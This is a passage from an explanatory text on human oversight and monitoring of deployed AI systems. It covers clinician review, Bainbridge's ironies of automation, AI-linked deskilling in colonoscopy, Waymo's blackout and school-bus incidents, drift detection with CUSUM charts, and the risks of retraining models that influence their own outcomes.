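BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it. In the United States, decision-support software can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the FDA's device regulation, if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. FDA guidance revised in January 2026 explains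 how the agency applies these conditions. A clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation may still not do so.

### The case against requiring oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that such requirements make people safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He says the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems by giving a false sense of security, and shift responsibility from the agencies and suppliers to the staff who operate the systems.

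An example in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* shows how demanding the overseer's job can be. An imaginary system called DocBot is right in 90% of cases, and doctors are right in 80%. Suppose that each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and that their errors are independent. The doctor and DocBot are both right in 72% of cases and disagree in 26%. If the doctor settles a share *r* of the disagreements correctly, their joint accuracy is

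0.72 + 0.26*r*.

This exceeds DocBot's 90% only if *r* is above about 69%. DocBot is right in 69% of the disagreements, so the doctor adds nothing unless she can tell in which ones it is wrong. To do that, she needs evidence that DocBot lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

One reply is that oversight fails when organisations neglect the conditions it needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four. In Faas and colleagues' summary, overseers need the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (they must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments support the view that people's reliance on AI changes with such conditions. Green's objection still applies to a rule that requires an overseer but does not require anyone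 to verify that the conditions hold.

Even a weak check reduces errors if the system would be the same without it, but Green's concern is that the promise of a check makes a worse system acceptable. Suppose a hospital would let a system run unattended only if its error rate were 5% or lower, but accepts one with an 8% error rate because a nurse will review the output. If she catches 20% of the errors, 6.4% of cases still go wrong. She would have to catch more than 37.5% of the errors for patients to be better off than with an unattended system that had a 5% error rate.

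Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review its case. Neely similarly wants organisations to show that their reviewers catch errors, although he would keep the reviewers. In the hospital example, before the system goes into use, a trial with planted errors could show whether the nurse catches more than 37.5% of them.

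## Planning for cases the system hands back to people

A nurse who reviews every output from a system sees many easy cases as well as the hard ones. Other systems handle routine cases themselves and refer the rest to a person. A driverless taxi may need a remote operator to decide whether it can cross a junction. Systems can also stop working completely. If a network failure shuts down a hospital's sepsis alerts, nurses have to screen every patient themselves. The people who take over in these situations often have little warning or recent practice.

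### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. She argued that designers often consider the human operator unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they don't know how to automate. He has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes him worse at both.

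An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a novice when he takes over. He also takes over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience.

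Taking over also requires time. Operators of manual plants would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm has to act on much less information.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

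The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a well-known case of pilots failing to take over safely from an automated system. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They put the plane into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. One accident can't show how often crews take over badly, though, because successful takeovers attract little attention.

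### Colonoscopy without the AI

A study in Poland measured how well doctors did without an AI system they had been using routinely. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four centres introduced such software in late 2021 for a trial in which it was switched on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared results without AI from about three months before the software was introduced and three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

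| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate in examinations done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, though this drop could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed.

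The study was observational, and other things besides the software changed between the two periods. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), said this increase in workload was a possible cause of the drop. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

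The results with AI switched on are another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, the detection rate with AI should have been about 36% of patients, but it was 25.3%. A loss of skill could lower the rates both with and without AI, but so could a heavier workload or healthier patients.

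Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. More practice may not help if the problem is attention rather than skill.

Bainbridge's first suggestion for preserving skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them a simulator if that was impractical. The Polish doctors had far more practice than that, because they did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the software arrived. If AI did cause the drop, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

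A clinic should therefore measure how well its doctors perform without the system, as well as schedule time for practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and another 820 afterwards. That is too many for most individual doctors, so clinics would have to pool their results. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order. In The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk say that their result does not mean doctors should avoid AI.

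Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. She thought it would be a mistake to make the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This is another reason to keep planted errors in a practice queue. She also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

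### A power cut in San Francisco

Even when staff are skilled, there can be too few of them. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in the city. Its cars had the correct rule for a dark traffic signal, which was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

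But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo added these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that a car with an unanswered request waits for a reply. Some cars waited in junctions and traffic lanes. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

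Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people were available at any one time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, which also reports 63 cases of cars stopped in junctions. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) estimates the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or about 36 for each helper. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

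The harm to emergency services is disputed. A city supervisor said stalled cars had kept emergency vehicles from reaching the burning substation, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo acknowledged to the regulator only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders. Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret.

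Accounts of the cause differ as well. Waymo blames the backlog of requests, while CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Both may have happened, but they need different remedies, since extra staff can't help a car that has no connection. The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

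### How the backlog grows

A queue with invented numbers shows how quickly such a service can fall behind. Suppose 40 operators can each clear two requests a minute, or 80 in total. On an ordinary day, cars send 40 requests a minute. During a power cut, they send 100. If the fleet is large enough that waiting cars barely reduce the flow of new requests, then

backlog after *t* minutes = (100 − 80) × *t*.

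After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting. Operators clear 80 a minute, so a car that sends a new request will wait 600 / 80 = 7.5 minutes. When the flow returns to 40 a minute, the backlog will take another 15 minutes to clear.

| Situation | Requests a minute | Operators can clear | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 40 | 80 | none | very short |
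| Power cut | 100 | 80 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| Power cut, and each case takes longer | 100 | 60 | 1,200 | 20 minutes |
| Power cut, with 20 more operators | 100 | 120 | none | very short |
| Power cut, but cars ask half as often | 50 | 80 | none | very short |

In the third row, unfamiliar scenes slow each operator from two requests a minute to one and a half. The wait nearly triples, even though the number of requests is the same. A plan that assumes the usual handling time will underestimate the wait in an emergency, when the cases are likely to be harder.

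Planners could not predict this from records of ordinary days. If cars need help independently of one another, the number of requests varies around 40 a minute with a standard deviation of about √40, or 6.3, so a capacity of 80 is more than six standard deviations above the average. This calculation does not apply during a power cut, when many cars need help at the same time for the same reason. Planners need to list the events that could affect many cases together, estimate how many requests each would cause and rehearse the worst of them.

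The same applies to a hospital that sends uncertain sepsis cases to a specialist nurse. During a flu outbreak, many patients at once will have a fever and a fast pulse, and some of the nurse's colleagues may be off sick. A company whose AI agents ask staff to approve unusual steps could face a similar rush if a shared database went down and every agent reported the same problem.

Hiring enough people for the worst day is expensive, and by Bainbridge's argument the extra operators would have little to do on other days and get out of practice. Reducing the number of requests may be cheaper. Waymo said after the power cut that it was giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. One confirmed report of a power cut could then replace hundreds of separate checks, but a mistake in that report would affect every car that relied on it.

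The order in which operators answer also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observed that some of the cars in San Francisco were blocking others, and warned that poor handling of the queue can cause spiralling delays. If 60 of the 600 waiting cars in the example are blocking a road, operators can free them in 45 seconds by dealing with them first. If they answer in order of arrival, some of those 60 will wait several minutes while traffic builds up behind them.

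Emergency services need a separate way to reach the company. A city employee who called Waymo that night was on hold for nearly an hour, and police had to help move cars at at least four junctions, according to testimony reported in Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo accepted responsibility for the communication failures.

Some experts want regulators to require proof that companies are ready for emergencies. In the Cyprus Mail, Koopman says a company that mishandles a power cut should have to show it can handle an earthquake, and the engineer Missy Cummings calls for federal rules on backup remote operations. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, says instead that regulators caused the trouble by requiring a mobile connection, and that the cars could have pulled over by themselves.

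Waymo's fix for power cuts did not end San Francisco's traffic problems. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards covering major events as well as emergencies.

### What to do while waiting

Even a well-staffed service will sometimes be slow to reply, so designers have to choose what the system does while it waits. Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4, which means they must handle failures and reach a safe stop without human help, within set limits. Smith says a car that just pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, the category that relies on a person to take over.

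Stopping is safe only in some places, even if it seems cautious. A car at a junction where the traffic lights are out could wait 20 seconds for an answer and, if none came, either cross under the four-way-stop rule or pull over. Crossing would be reasonable if the request was only a routine double-check. If the software could not detect whether the way was clear, the car should pull over, because crossing would be dangerous. The software would therefore need to record why it sent each request.

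The drug alert in the Pennsylvania trial also had a risky default of withholding the drug while the clinician sought approval from the pharmacy. For a possible sepsis case, a better default might be to repeat the vital signs and draw blood for tests while the nurse waits for a doctor. Those steps save time if the patient is septic and do little harm if the patient is well.

Bainbridge advises that the system shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. Otherwise, the response depends on how fast the failure develops. If people have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can take over. If the failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

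### A school bus in Austin

The safe default for a car facing a stopped school bus is to stay where it is. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the incident, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

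School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blames the remote agent. The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB's findings are preliminary and it has not determined the probable cause. In January 2026, the NTSB expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months.

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses illegally for months, and the earlier incidents had a different cause. According to Waymo's recall document, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software was designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which included school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could therefore drive on to get out of the bus's way. The rules to stop for school buses and to avoid holding up priority vehicles were both sensible, but they conflicted, and the software gave priority to the wrong one.

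Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The later incident in January shows that a human answer can lead to the same violation even when the car has stopped correctly.

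On 9 November 2026, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

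Waymo also claims that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. This is a strong argument against taking the cars off the road, but a good average across millions of miles can hide a poor record in one uncommon situation.

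Waymo said it was confident that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen Waymo violations in Austin by late January, about halfway through the school year. Waymo cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers there. At that pace, Waymo's cars would commit about 50 violations a year, or 0.5% of the human total. A fair comparison also requires the number of encounters, because Waymo's cars would have a better record only if they met stopped school buses more than 0.5% as often as human drivers did.

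### Helping the helper to disagree

The remote agent in Austin received a yes-or-no question. The preliminary report doesn't describe what the agent could see. A still picture can show a flashing light as off, and the other vehicles driving past may have made it look as if the bus wasn't loading. A better request would include several seconds of video, the reason the car had stopped, and a "can't tell" option that would keep the car stopped.

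The system should also take its own evidence into account when it receives an answer. Suppose a car's software estimates a 90% probability that a bus has active signals, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. If an agent says no, the probability that the signals are active is still

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

That is far too high to justify driving past children. If a second agent independently says no, the probability falls to about 0.4%. The agents must work separately, because two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. A second check takes another operator's time, so the designers could require one only when the first answer contradicts strong evidence from the car and a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

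## Monitoring and updating a system in use

New reports from the Austin school district showed that Waymo's software update had not solved its school bus problem. Failures in a hospital can be much harder to see. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a computer scientist describes a laboratory system that generated wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. A sepsis model that used those results could have kept producing plausible scores throughout.

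### What staff can watch

A hospital can monitor the data going into a system, the scores it produces, what staff do with those scores and what happens to the patients. The input data and scores are available soonest, but they are the least direct evidence of the system's accuracy.

| What to watch | When a change shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: missing, late or unusual readings | Minutes to days | Readings that look normal but now mean something else |
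| Outputs: scores and number of alerts | Hours to days | Whether patients are sicker or the system is faulty |
| Overrides: how often staff reject alerts | Days to weeks | Wrong alerts that staff accept, and patients with no alert |
| Calibration: stated risks against observed rates | Once outcomes are known | Whether treatment or a fault caused the mismatch |
| Outcomes: missed cases and false alarms | Once outcomes are known | Illness that nobody diagnosed |

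Override rates are of little use if staff already reject most alerts. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an early warning score at two American hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts in a year, of which nurses ignored 86%. Even if the score had become much less accurate, the override rate could not have risen much.

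In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) compared these signals in four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation. The study followed each system for 18 to 24 months, and nobody changed its model or alert thresholds in that time. It took 3 to 14 days to learn whether a patient had sepsis, and 2 to 8 weeks to confirm a diagnosis in the outpatient clinics. The table shows the sepsis system and one that predicted bad outcomes from scans.

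| | Before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Sepsis: calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Scans: AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Scans: calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope is *b* in the recalibration formula given earlier. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the stated risks are too extreme. The sepsis system's later intercept, *a*, was −0.41. If the slope and intercept come from the same fitted line, a stated risk of 80% corresponded to a real risk of about 63%, and a stated risk of 5% to about 8%.

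The sepsis system's AUROC barely changed in the first six months, although its risk estimates were already becoming inaccurate. Staff who watched only AUROC would have missed this. The scan system's AUROC did fall early, so a hospital needs to monitor both AUROC and the accuracy of the risk estimates.

Missing and late inputs also increased, often before calibration worsened. In the sepsis system, missing inputs were much more strongly associated with poor calibration than changes in patient demographics were (standardised coefficients of −0.38 and −0.04). The gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and nursing records. This is a good reason to monitor inputs, which can be done without diagnoses. But the study covers one organisation, and the missing data may have reflected some other change on the wards.

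### Can a change in inputs foretell lost accuracy?

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019. They trained models on each year's admissions to predict death in hospital, then tested them on every other year's.

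The inputs fell into two groups of years, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. Sensitivity, one measure of the models' accuracy, split almost the same way, except that 2014 fell in the later group. Models did best on years from their own group. If the years had been grouped at random, the chance of a match this close would have been about 2%.

That test treats the 12 years as unrelated, but neighbouring years resemble each other. Both splits also have a single explanation, the 2015 switch by American hospitals from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to the much larger ICD-10 set. Admission dates in the records are also disguised, which can move an admission by a year. The inputs and the accuracy changed at about the same time, so the study doesn't show that the change in inputs gave advance warning of the change in accuracy. It does show that a hospital should retest its models when it changes its coding system.

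### The Veterans algorithm

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to estimate the risk that each of more than 5 million veterans will go into hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the algorithm's original formula, trained on 2016 records, to 27.8 million yearly observations. They used scores from each December between 2016 and 2020 and outcomes from the following March. Their main analysis treated the top 10% of scores as high risk.

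| Year of score | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 18% | 18% | 16% | 14% |

There was no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. The positive predictive value then fell, mostly for outcomes measured during the COVID-19 pandemic. It dropped by 4.0 percentage points over the whole period. The final year had an estimated 18,288 more false positives than the 2016 rate would have produced, out of about 470,000.

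Kolla and colleagues found two possible causes of the drift. Fewer veterans went into hospital or died, and 19 of the algorithm's inputs had shifted. Most of those inputs were records of clinic visits, hospital stays, vital signs and laboratory tests. But retraining the algorithm without the shifted inputs did not reduce the drift.

A short calculation suggests why. The algorithm always flags 10% of veterans, so its positive predictive value is

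sensitivity × prevalence / 10%.

With the 2016 sensitivity of 48.4% and the 2020 prevalence of 2.97%, this gives 14.4%, almost exactly the observed figure. The lower prevalence therefore accounts for nearly all the drop, and the algorithm ranked patients about as well as before. Some veterans may have stayed away from hospital during the pandemic although they were just as ill, in which case part of the "drift" was a change in how well the label reflected illness.

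The change still mattered to people who used the flags. Several offices tracked the share of high-risk veterans who received palliative care, which barely moved, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. Among the high-risk veterans who received it, however, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%, a rise that the tracked figure did not reveal.

### A control chart for weekly errors

Error counts vary from week to week even when nothing is wrong. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, helps staff tell a lasting increase from an unlucky week. Suppose clinicians check the same number of outputs each week and normally find an average of four errors. They want to know soon if the average rises to eight. Each week they update a running total, *S*, with that week's errors, *x*:

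*S*_new = max(0, *S*_old + *x* − 6).

They subtract 6 because it is halfway between the normal average and the one they want to detect. The total rises in weeks when the count is above 6 and falls back towards zero when it is below. If the counts are 5, 3, 8, 7 and 9, the totals are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 6. With a threshold of 4, the chart raises an alarm in the fifth week.

The threshold determines how the chart trades false alarms against delay. These averages assume that errors occur independently, so that the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

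| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay if errors rise to 8 a week | Delay if errors rise to 6 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| 4 | 80 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 7.0 weeks |
| 6 | 373 weeks | 3.6 weeks | 11.9 weeks |

A high threshold adds little delay when the system suddenly gets much worse, but it delays the detection of a small decline by weeks. A simpler rule is to investigate any week with at least 10 errors. This rule would detect a rise to six errors a week in about 12 weeks, as would the chart with a threshold of 6, but it would give a false alarm about every 123 weeks, three times as often as the chart.

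The time needed to confirm errors adds to these figures. If clinicians need two weeks to find out who had sepsis, a 2.6-week delay becomes 4.6 weeks. Running several charts also produces more false alarms. A hospital with 20 independent charts, each with a threshold of 4, should expect a false alarm about every four weeks.

### Monitoring without right answers

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested charts of this kind in a simulation at two NHS trusts in Britain. The monitoring was federated, meaning X-rays stayed at each site and only summary results went to a shared dashboard. The researchers ran 1,462 old chest X-rays through two commercial AI products. They had no confirmed diagnoses to compare with the output, so they monitored the images, the AI's findings and how often readers agreed with the AI. Some of the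 researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

For each type of finding, the researchers used a CUSUM chart to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report it, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. They set the limits by simulation so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Most findings were stable, but four set off an alarm. With 40 charts, chance alone would produce two alarms on average, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts. An alarm also can't show whether the AI or the patients had changed.

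The image check flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at one site, and most of those 78 had real problems, such as poor positioning. The count itself means little, because the cut-off was set using the same images and was bound to flag somewhat under a tenth of them.

Eight readers accepted or rejected the AI's output in ten sessions over three months. At one site, agreement with the AI stayed level. At the other, where junior doctors fitted the work around clinical duties, it rose from about 70% to over 80%. The rise may reflect growing automation bias, or the readers may have learned when the AI was reliable. The study had no correct answers to check their decisions against, so its results fit either explanation.

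The simulation showed that the monitoring can run inside a hospital, but not that it prevents harm. The researchers could analyse images and AI findings from only one site, because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days and they went to collect the second site's data too late.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Even complete outcome data can mislead, because staff act on the system's predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The records then contain a high predicted risk and no fall, so effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate.

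A prediction of poor survival can instead make a model appear correct. In another of their examples, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO and they die, which seems to confirm the prediction. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that such predictions obstruct learning even when the patients would have died anyway, because nobody finds out what treatment could have done.

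van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre has been giving all its end-stage patients radiotherapy and decides to limit it to those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit most. With invented figures for 200 patients:

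| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months when all are treated | Alive at six months under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

Whether a change in AUROC is good news therefore depends on whom the model selects for treatment and what happened before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the possibilities:

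| The model selects for treatment | Treated before the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The proof covers a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the mix of patients stays the same. A sepsis alert is closest to the table's bottom row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. But doctors treat many septic patients without an alert, so a hospital can't rely on the table to judge its alert system.

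They also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions. If 40% of a group developed sepsis before the alerts were introduced, and 40% still do, the alerts have not helped that group.

Poor calibration may be an early sign of failure, but it can also arise because staff act on a system's warnings and prevent the predicted outcome. In Kopanitsa's sepsis system, predicted risks above about 21% were too high, as we would expect if staff were preventing sepsis in patients with high scores. The increase in missing data, however, supports the explanation that the system's predictions had become less accurate. Kopanitsa acknowledges that a system's own effects can distort the outcomes, but the study didn't measure whether patients did better.

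When fewer patients go into shock than a model predicted, the model may overstate the risk, or its alerts may be helping staff prevent some cases. A hospital can test which is true by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients. Suppose the model gives 200 patients a 40% risk of shock, and staff see the alerts for a random 100 of them. If 20 of those patients go into shock and 40 of the other 100 do, the model is accurate and the alerts are preventing shock. If 20 in each group do, the model overstates the risk and the alerts make no difference.

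Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals, but warn that these are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Hiding a useful warning also raises an ethical problem, which the ethics board noted in the Pennsylvania drug-alert trial.

### Why retraining can make things worse

Retraining a model on recent records, the obvious remedy when its predictions stop matching the outcomes, can undo the good the model did if it has influenced those records.

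Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of septic shock under ordinary care. Staff watch patients more closely when the predicted risk is higher, and each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the real risk by half a point. The share who go into shock is then

real risk = 40% − 0.5 × predicted risk.

Each time the hospital retrains the model, its new prediction is the rate that staff have just observed.

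| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Patients who go into shock |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% |
| Retrained once | 20% | 30% |
| Retrained twice | 30% | 25% |
| Retrained three times | 25% | 27.5% |
| After many rounds | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The original model looks badly wrong because it predicts twice as many cases of shock as occur. The final model is perfectly calibrated, but a third more patients go into shock with it in use than with the original.

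*Performative Prediction* (2020) provides the general theory. It calls predictions performative if they affect the data they are about. Let *D*(*θ*) be the cases that arise when people use model *θ*. The model's performative risk is its average error on those cases:

PR(*θ*) = E[loss(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the cases it produces would leave it unchanged, as with the 26.7% prediction. Repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. For example, if each percentage point of predicted risk lowered the real risk by a full point, the prediction would alternate between 40% and 0% indefinitely.

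Limiting how much a model changes at each retraining can prevent such swings. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method that does this by adding a penalty for moving away from the previous version. In the alternating example, moving only halfway from 40% towards the observed 0% would give a prediction of 20%. The real risk would then also be 20%, and the model would stop changing.

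Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can have a much higher performative risk than the best available model. In the table's example, a prediction of 32.5% has the lowest average squared error, although only about 24% of patients would then go into shock. Squared error measures prediction error, not patients' health, and the original 40% prediction prevented more shock despite its larger error.

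Retraining is even more dangerous when acting on a prediction makes it come true. In the ECMO example, no transplant patient in the records survived, so retraining lowers the model's predicted survival for these patients from 9% to 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the model can't learn this from the records of a hospital that never offers them ECMO.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. The model could then learn more from patients whose doctors had no prediction or treated them despite a poor one. This leaves less data to learn from, and the patients whom doctors treat despite a poor prediction may be unusually healthy, so the model could overestimate how much treatment would help others.

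Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that estimate each patient's outcome under a stated treatment, such as survival with and without ECMO. A doctor could then see who would benefit, not just who is likely to die. Ideally, developers would build these models from randomised trial data. With ordinary records, they must assume they have measured every important reason why some patients got the treatment and others didn't.

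### Recalibrate, retrain or switch off

Before changing a model, staff should check its inputs. Retraining on the faulty laboratory results would have fitted the model to the fault, and its predictions could have gone wrong again once someone repaired the laboratory system. If the inputs are sound, staff have four main options.

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The ranking is sound but the stated risks are wrong | Lowering risks that were right before staff acted |
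| Scheduled retraining | Practice changes slowly | Replacing a model that still works |
| Triggered retraining | A chart shows a large, lasting change | Too few cases from the new conditions |
| Withdrawal | The cause is unknown and errors could do serious harm | Losing the correct warnings too |

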